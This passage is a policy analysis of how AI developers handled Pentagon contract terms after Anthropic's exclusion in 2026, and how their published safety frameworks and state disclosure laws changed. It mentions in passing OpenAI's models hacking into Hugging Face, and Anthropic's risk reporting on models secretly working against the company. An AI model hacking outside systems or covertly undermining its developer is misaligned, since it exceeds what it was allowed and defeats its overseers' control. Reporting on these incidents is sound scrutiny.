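Google has largely given up this protection. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Under its contract, the technology "is not intended" and "should not be used" for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. Experts told Nolan that these phrases impose no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, found nothing in Google's deal equivalent to OpenAI's guarantee on surveillance, though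 he cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called Google's terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

### Support for Anthropic in public

The punishment did not frighten the whole industry into silence. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and that it had told the government so. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and Altman kept pressing for this after signing. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court under their own names. Microsoft continued to offer Claude to customers other than the Pentagon.

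Executives also kept endorsing the limits. A Google spokesperson told Axios in April that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". OpenAI lists three red lines, compared with Anthropic's two. The third is automated high-stakes decisions, such as "social credit" scores.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all accepted the Pentagon's term. OpenAI and Google kept talking publicly about their restrictions, but signed contracts in which most of the restriction depends on existing law or on language nobody can enforce. A developer afraid only of publicity would have kept its restriction and stopped talking about it. This suggests that the two companies saw less danger in stating their views than in refusing the Pentagon. OpenAI also openly criticized the designation and kept its contract, which slightly favors the appeals court's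 account of the motive over Judge Lin's. But OpenAI was criticizing the treatment of a competitor, and officials might have reacted differently to a supplier that attacked their demand on its own behalf.

Google's secrecy did not protect a restriction either, because officials already knew what the company had conceded. The secrecy kept that information from employees and the public. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company never clearly told staff it was negotiating or had signed, and that the deal felt as if it had been done "in the dark".

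### Whether the threat changed their answers

Officials hoped that the other three developers would learn from Anthropic's treatment. One official acknowledged to Axios in February that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with them. Officials later hoped that the May agreements with those developers would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a *New York Times* report that Warren cited.

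It is much harder to show that the threat worked, because the same event made refusal riskier and acceptance more profitable. Until February, Anthropic was the only developer in the classified market. Its removal by the Pentagon let any rival take its place, and even a company with no fear of retaliation would have wanted to. xAI's early signature added to the temptation. Just Security urged the leading developers to reject the demand together, arguing that the scarcity of advanced models gave them leverage only if they used it collectively. One of them was already selling to the Pentagon on its terms when that advice appeared.

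There is no sign that the risk of retaliation deterred xAI. It accepted the Pentagon's term before the government punished Anthropic, and it apparently had no restriction to give up. xAI would probably have signed the same contract if the government had left Anthropic alone.

Google probably wanted the business anyway. It had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier, and it told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. But it was still willing to turn down some military work, and did so without any reported penalty. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by Tom's Hardware. Withdrawing from a contest is a smaller affront than refusing a term the Pentagon calls essential.

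Fear may have affected how much Google conceded. Google has a larger and older federal business than OpenAI, including cloud services for the Pentagon, and its terms are weaker, as we would expect if exposure to the government mattered. Nolan noted that Google could defend the deal by citing the legal and business risks of refusing. But Google also faced less criticism. Its employees' letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, compared with thousands in 2018, and former staff said that layoffs and tighter control of internal communication had made organizing harder. The researcher thought management was hoping that people had "moved on" after the outcry over OpenAI. With only two companies to compare, exposure to the government and lack of scrutiny explain the difference equally well.

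OpenAI is the most likely of the three to have been deterred, at least in part. It had a restriction it said it cared about, was undecided before the punishment, and went from "not close" to signed in four days. Altman said the company was trying to "avoid a much worse outcome", which is the closest any executive at the three companies has come to saying the threat influenced a decision. But he was talking about the Pentagon's conflict with the whole industry, and OpenAI also gave other reasons, including that it wanted to support the military and that its safeguards had only recently become good enough for classified work.

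OpenAI's later conduct is evidence against a strong deterrent effect. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and within three days of announcing the deal Altman had asked Michael to rework it. A company terrified of offending the Pentagon would not have reopened a contract it had just signed. Pressure from customers and staff led OpenAI to obtain a restriction on purchased data that it had failed to get, or had not thought to ask for, when only the government was pressing it. The threat probably hurried OpenAI into the deal and made outright refusal look reckless, but it did not stop the company from asking for stricter terms.

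The other five companies are less informative. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sell chips, software or computing power to the Pentagon and had a great deal to lose, but there is no evidence that any of them gave up a military restriction to sign. Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July.

Competition explains most of the other developers' responses. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* observed that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in, and OpenAI did so within hours. Hegseth's January memorandum had already made the term a condition of sale, so the supply chain threat matters only for a company that would otherwise have given up the sale. Drafts from OpenAI's negotiations before and after February 27 would be the best evidence of whether the threat influenced the company.

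### The term outside the Pentagon

In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a similar term for civilian contracts. Its draft clause would have required suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable license to use their AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the clause would have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including suppliers' safety policies.

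The GSA softened its proposed AI contract clause after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the June redraft limited the license to the purposes and scope of each contract. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) described further concessions after the agency received more than 75 comments over the summer. The new version also requires suppliers to tell the government within seven days if they materially weaken a model's safety guardrails. The clause took effect on October 19 as a temporary departure from the agency's own regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

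This episode is good evidence against a general chilling effect, because companies criticized a government contract term on the record months after Anthropic was punished, and got it changed. But their objections were largely about data, intellectual property and liability, and a supplier takes less political risk by complaining about those than by refusing to support a weapon. The final clause still overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), though fewer usage restrictions should conflict with it without the broad license.

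National security agencies have less flexibility because the June 5 directive against usage limits set by suppliers extends the Pentagon's position to other buyers without a new law.

The Senate's version of the annual defense authorization bill goes in the other direction. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), including a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026), but Congress had not enacted it by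 early December.

An "all lawful uses" contract forbids whatever the law forbids. If Congress required human control over lethal force, the requirement would therefore apply under all of these contracts, including those of developers that never asked for it. No company would have to risk retaliation by insisting on it alone.

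## How published safety frameworks changed from 2023 to 2026, and why

If the punishment of Anthropic made companies wary of safety promises in general, the effect should appear in their safety frameworks, which the Pentagon's demands did not address. But developers had been revising their frameworks since October 2024, 16 months before Hegseth's ultimatum, and many of those revisions had already loosened them.

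### From joint promises to separate frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts. They also promised to protect the models from theft and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments set no level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

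At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies chose the thresholds themselves, and nobody could fine a company for missing the deadline.

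| Date | Framework | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready | New |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, trial version | Bars release of models rated above "medium" risk after safeguards | New |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Names dangerous capabilities to test for | New |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds a threshold for AI research; replaces fixed tests with general requirements | Broader but vaguer |
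| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, second version | Adds deceptive AI; links the value of its safeguards to rivals' conduct | Mixed |
| February 2025 | Meta, first version | Promises to stop developing models with "critical" risks | New |
| February 2025 | xAI, draft | Covers only future models | New |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds thresholds; stops promising to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
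| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a risky system | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excludes more insiders from its security standard | Looser |
| August 2025 | xAI, final version | Sets numerical limits; replaces "would" with "may" in places | Mixed |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, third version | Adds harmful manipulation; reviews some internal uses of models | Stricter |
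| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the unilateral promise to pause; adds Risk Reports | Looser but better documented |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Clarifies thresholds; changes who reviews and reads the reports | Mostly clearer |

Meta and xAI published within days of the Seoul deadline, so the deadline explains the burst of activity in February 2025 better than Trump's return to office the month before. xAI promised in its draft to publish a final version within three months, but took six. It also set numerical limits, which can be precise but weak. On one test of honesty, for example, its limit was that a model should lie less than half of the time.

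In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

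Anthropic loosened its framework in small steps. The first version required testers to leave a sixfold safety margin, so that a model would not cross a dangerous threshold before the next round of tests. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and said it could not confidently make such predictions with its methods. The new version required only informal estimates. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

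Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the month it first applied the standard. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not require protection against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. From May 14, it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but the company reached this view just before it would have had to meet the stricter wording.

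One change in 2025 does look political. *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* (TechCrunch, 2025) reported in early March that Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments from its online transparency hub, a change first noticed by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January, so a company that wanted to please the new administration had an obvious reason to remove Biden's name from its website. Anthropic changed course after the deletion became public, saying that it remained committed to the promises and would add a section showing how it was meeting them. If the motive was political, Anthropic hid the commitments without withdrawing them.

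### How well developers kept their promises

Three groups of researchers scored the companies in 2025, before the ultimatum. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies' disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average company earned just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average score for protecting models from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero in that category.

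These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also score zero. The low score on theft is still informative because the companies had promised the public that they would protect their models, and most gave people no way to tell whether they had.

For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, had eight specialists grade eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent the most extreme risks.

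*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they publish. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall came from new questions and a different group of companies, so the true decline was probably smaller than 18 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

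Developers were already keeping their voluntary promises unevenly in 2025, and they appear to have been publishing less than before. If they published still less in 2026, part of the decline would have continued that trend, and any later study of the ultimatum's effect has to allow for this.

### What version 3.0 took away

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (2026) dropped that commitment and promises a delay in only two situations, both limited to "highly capable" models. These are models that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically speed it up, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

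In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all of its competitors at the frontier can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own safety measures are as good as theirs.

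These promises do not cover the most likely case, in which a careless competitor is close behind Anthropic. Amodei wrote in November that America's leading AI companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that one promise requires. The other promise does not apply if even one competitor is careless.

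The old promise was also weaker than many readers believed. The original version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI points out that Anthropic broadened this exception in an October 2024 footnote, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI published a similar clause six months later.

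The rewrite mainly reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and need a reason to lower them, but under the new policy it starts from weaker safeguards and needs a reason to raise them. This matters because evidence about competitors is usually poor. When Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, the new policy doesn't require the stronger safeguards that the old one kept in place.

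Anthropic also moved its most demanding security goal, protection against theft by state-backed hackers, into its recommendations for the whole industry. It dropped its promise that, once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, it would make a formal argument that it had controlled the risks. But it kept every safeguard already in operation.

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes more information. Its Risk Reports cover some models that it uses internally but has not released. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The company has kept at least some of these smaller promises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a detailed section on the danger that the company's models might secretly work against it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company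 also finished one goal, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early.

GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. But this argument depends on the old promise having had no effect. A company that has promised to pause must at least explain itself in public when it doesn't, and GovAI accepts that such an explanation would have drawn far more scrutiny than a Risk Report will.

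### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, the country had "an anti-regulatory political climate", and the strictest safeguards would be very hard for a company to achieve alone.

The threshold for biological weapons is an example of this ambiguity. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would alert governments and competitors to the danger, but this could not work when it was unclear whether a model had reached the threshold.

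Anthropic cited the research organization RAND on the strictest safeguards. RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

The political reason Anthropic gave for the change was that the federal government had not passed safety rules binding on every developer, so no law would hold its rivals to the same standard. It did not say that officials might punish a company for having a strict framework. By its own account, then, politics contributed to the change, but not through fear of retaliation. The lack of federal rules would have been a problem even if Hegseth had never threatened anyone.

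Some critics rejected the reasons altogether. The Center for AI Safety attributed the change to profit and argued that each loosened commitment speeds up the race and gives every company a reason to loosen more. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling regulation. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. GovAI argued more mildly that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that bind all of them.

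Chris Painter, a director at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, liked the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a fixed line can justify each small increase in risk and never reach a point where it has to stop. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, which includes his comments, was one of the first articles to connect the rewrite with the Pentagon. It noted that Anthropic had dropped its central safety promise on the day the ultimatum became public, and that neither the company's announcement nor its interview with *Time* mentioned the dispute.

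### Why the shared date proves little

Anthropic had written much of version 3.0 before Hegseth made his threat. The Roadmap was a central part of the new policy, and Anthropic's archive of Roadmap goals includes one dated February 19, five days before the ultimatum. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change since around early 2025, well before the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions that fall.

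The ultimatum could still have affected the final decision or the publication date. The board had to approve the new policy, and its members knew about the Pentagon's pressure. A company that expected a week of favorable coverage for its courage might also choose that week to release unfavorable news. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and it would explain the timing of the announcement but not its content.

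The rewrite would also have made little sense as a concession to the Pentagon. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on military use, and two days later the company refused. A company acting out of fear of retaliation would have given him something he had asked for. The best counterargument is that the old framework might one day have forced Anthropic to withhold a model the military wanted, and that dropping the promise to pause removed this risk. But the company could have used its existing exception to avoid that, with much less embarrassment.

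### Competition, difficulty, money or fear

Developers began adding exceptions for rivals' behavior to their frameworks before the government threatened any of them, as we would expect if competition caused the loosening. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind qualified its safeguards in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause that April. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also attributed version 3.0 of the company's framework to competition, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

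Competition is also a convenient excuse, because every company can blame the others. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". The threat from competitors was real, but Anthropic withdrew its promise because of what they might do later, and had not yet fallen behind by keeping it.

The difficulty of the safeguards better explains which promises Anthropic dropped and when. It kept the protections it had already built and dropped the ones it did not know how to build. Its revisions tended to come shortly before a promise would have become hard to keep. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said its newest model had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold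 would have obliged Anthropic to make the formal argument that version 3.0 no longer requires.

The revisions could cluster around the thresholds because companies learned how hard their promises were to keep only when they tried, or because they never meant to keep them. According to GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. An evaluator who knows that a positive result could halt the company's work may find reasons to doubt it. Removing that consequence makes it easier for evaluators to be honest, but it also makes their results less important.

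Commercial pressure, which is hard to separate from competition, probably made the promise to pause harder to defend inside Anthropic, but it does not explain the whole rewrite. The company raised $30 billion in February, and a promise to stop work is an obvious risk to an investment of that size. However, a company interested only in money would have had little reason to add the Risk Reports, which describe its products' dangers in detail and give journalists and lawyers material to use against it.

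Fear of political retaliation is the explanation that fits the record worst. If it were the main cause, Anthropic should have loosened its framework more after February 24 than before. It did the reverse, as the changelog in the current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, shows. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises don't cover. This creates no obligation, but a company trying to avoid the subject would not have raised it. Later that month Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports.

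The July revision was more mixed. Anthropic had promised to show the unredacted reports to all employees with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. It also promised to tell the public, in general terms, when it removes material from a report. None of the four revisions after the ultimatum weakened a safeguard as much as the changes of 2024 and 2025 did.

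Anthropic is a poor test of deterrence, however, because the government had already punished it. Its rivals had more to lose by attracting attention. In 2025, the companies with large federal businesses did not have the weakest frameworks, although they should have if exposure to the government explained a framework's quality. Google had the largest and oldest federal business of the four rivals and made its framework stricter that September. Meta, which was not among the eight companies that signed classified agreements in May 2026, had one of the lowest safety grades. xAI had a Pentagon award and also scored poorly, but its owner mocks safety policies as "woke", so the company didn't need a threat of retaliation to write a weak framework.

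Those comparisons cover the general political climate of 2025, not the ultimatum. To measure the ultimatum's effect, we would have to compare how the four rivals revised their frameworks after February 2026. Those revisions would be hard to interpret because, on the same day that Hegseth threatened Anthropic, the company dropped the best-known promise from its safety framework, which was the best known in the industry. GovAI worried at the time that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A rival that loosened its framework that spring could have been afraid of the Pentagon or copying Anthropic, and its new text would look the same in either case.

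The government was also asking for some kinds of safety work in 2026. Besides the June order on testing before release, it backed outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to those his company had already taken. These signals would have given developers more reason to fear a fight over military use than one over testing.

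### When the old promise would have mattered

Anthropic called more openly for slower AI development over the course of 2026. In September, Amodei argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. That same month, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. On October 19, the company went further and said it would produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

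Then, on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, the point that the old policy had been written for (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold is a doubling of the speed of AI progress, with AI responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic based this claim on what it expected from future models, and said that its newest released model had probably not reached the threshold by itself.

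Under the old policy, a model at roughly this level would have required much stronger safeguards or a pause. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic revised the definition in April and July, and the old policy judged each model separately. Under the new policy, the company must carry out and report on a list of security and monitoring projects, but it doesn't have to pause. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarized a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated this part of its framework just before its initial public offering.

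Withdrawing the promise drew public criticism. On November 18, a group of prominent figures published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Their main complaint was that Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision to drop the promise to pause. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026).

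In models of tied hands, the embarrassment from this kind of criticism is supposed to hold a company to its word. The criticism came nine months after the withdrawal, and the share sale still went ahead. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic lost any customers or recruits because of it. But new investors were about to judge the company, and it was competing for researchers who care about safety, so it had reason to take the criticism seriously.

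The statement also singled out the developer that had once promised the most. Meta and xAI had never been known for a promise to pause, and no comparable campaign called them unsafe for lacking one. Tegmark had said in March that Anthropic attracted particular criticism because it "always talk[s] such a big game about safety". A cautious lawyer at another company could conclude that ambitious promises are dangerous because withdrawing one will bring more criticism than never having made it. That would lead to fewer public safety commitments, even without any threat from the government.

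On November 30 Anthropic announced restrictions that came close to a partial pause. Amodei said the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and its alignment work (making the model behave as intended). If competitors are usually about three months apart, Anthropic gave up roughly half of a typical lead. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up.

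Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz reported that the company called this waiting period experimental. In the same essay, Amodei described a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

These steps are evidence that neither fear of the government nor desire for revenue fully explains version 3.0. Anthropic published a call for new AI laws while officials were still excluding it from military work, which a company frightened of the government would not have done. It also delayed its next product, which it would not have done if it were interested only in revenue. In this case Anthropic was stricter in practice than its framework required. The announcement came 12 days after the critics' statement, which may have encouraged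 it, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made the new promises, the 14-day wait and the pause on releases, in an essay. He wrote that the company hoped to formalize the steps "over time", but when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, the newest version of the framework listed there was still the one from July. The company can therefore abandon the promises without revising its framework or asking its board to approve the change.

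## What outsiders can check when promises become vague or private

To hold a developer to a promise, outsiders must learn what it promised, see what it did, decide whether that broke the promise, and penalize the developer if it did. If any of these steps fails, the developer can break the promise without being penalized.

Suppose a developer publishes two promises. One restricts usage: "Customers may not use our models for mass surveillance of Americans." The other covers testing: "Before each release, an outside laboratory will test whether the model helps novices make biological weapons. We will publish the result on release day."

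Anyone can check whether the laboratory's result appeared on release day. If it didn't, customers, journalists or a regulator can respond to the breach. The main weakness is that the laboratory may have run a poor test, and readers of a short summary might not notice.

The surveillance ban is much harder to check because the surveillance would happen on the customer's computers, where the developer may not see it. So even a clear, published ban fails at the second step unless someone leaks the facts.

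| What the developer does | Effect on the surveillance ban | Effect on the testing promise |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it clear and public | Outsiders know the rule but rarely see the conduct | All four steps can work |
| Drops it | Outsiders can criticize the withdrawal, but later surveillance breaks no promise | Outsiders can criticize the withdrawal, but a skipped test breaks no promise |
| Blurs it | Outsiders rarely see the conduct and can't judge it if they do | Outsiders see what the developer publishes but can't say whether it is enough |
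| Makes it privately | Only the developer and the customer can enforce it | Only the recipient can check it |

Vague wording therefore does more harm to the testing promise, which outsiders could enforce if it were clear. But clear wording still matters for the ban, because an engineer has to recognize a request as forbidden before deciding whether to report it.

### Laws that require publication

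The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which has applied since January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. According to PolicyRisk, they must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason. When they release a model, they must also publish a report that covers the model's intended uses and the restrictions that apply to customers generally.

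New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March that brought the act closer to California's law. The amendments also gave the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has since passed a similar law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reported in October.

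The European Union relies more on reports to a regulator. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the law firm BCLP, a developer that signs the safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models before selling it in Europe. The code requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the regulator may know a good deal that the public does not.

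The New York figures below come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and the European dates from SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
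| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The attorney general and the financial regulator | The AI Office |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Enforceable for new models since August 2026, for older ones from 2027 |

These laws cover the testing promise much better than the surveillance ban. California requires developers to publish restrictions that apply to customers generally, which does not include a special term in a Pentagon contract. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. A developer could therefore comply with all three laws without disclosing what limits, if any, it had agreed with the Pentagon.

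Federal officials have been trying to override the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that on December 11, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to block it.

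Congress has considered at least two bills. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their bill would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws while letting Washington block unsafe models. At the end of that month, Congress was still at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety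 commitments*.

Accountability depends more on what replaces the state laws than on whether Congress overrides them. Outsiders could learn more from twice-yearly audits with published results than they do from SB 53. If Congress removed the state duties without replacing them, publishing a framework would again be voluntary, and officials could again punish a developer for publishing one.

### What a duty to publish changes

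The threat of retaliation can deter a developer from making a safety commitment only if the commitment is voluntary. California's SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to publish a safety framework, so they can't lawfully delete it or show it only to officials. If a Pentagon official complains about the framework, the company can reply that California requires it. Its largest rivals must publish one too, so having a framework no longer makes a company stand out.

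The duty is limited because the developer still decides most of what its framework promises. A company that fears retaliation can publish a less demanding one. SB 53 requires it to give a reason for the change, so outsiders at least learn that the company has lowered its standards and can challenge its explanation.

The fines are also small. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic took in $1 million, the maximum fine, about every eight minutes. The government's full measures threatened a loss of plausibly $3 billion, equal to 3,000 maximum fines. A developer facing that choice would not keep a strict framework just to avoid a fine in California.

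An investigation can hurt a developer much more. In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation after OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can force a developer to hand over internal emails and test results that no framework would have revealed. It therefore helps with the second step, seeing what the developer did, as well as with imposing consequences.

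In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have hoped to shape the amendments or repair its reputation. But it was publicly supporting a state AI law while the president was trying to weaken such laws, and a company afraid of federal retaliation would probably have avoided doing that.

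### How liability rewards vague wording

The laws that require a framework also make it risky to write a precise one, because California can fine a developer that "fails to comply with its own AI framework", according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of "loss of control", the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In September, the Midas Project, the watchdog group, accused it of releasing its Astra models without them and possibly violating SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has confirmed the accusation, but the group could make it only because OpenAI had named the kind of assessment it would publish. A rival that had promised to "consider relevant risks" could have published just as little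 without giving the group grounds to accuse it.

Consumer protection law can also discourage developers from making specific public statements about safety. In mid-November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He also calls the company a public nuisance in the suit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). If the state wins its deception claim, other developers will have reason to cut such statements from their websites.

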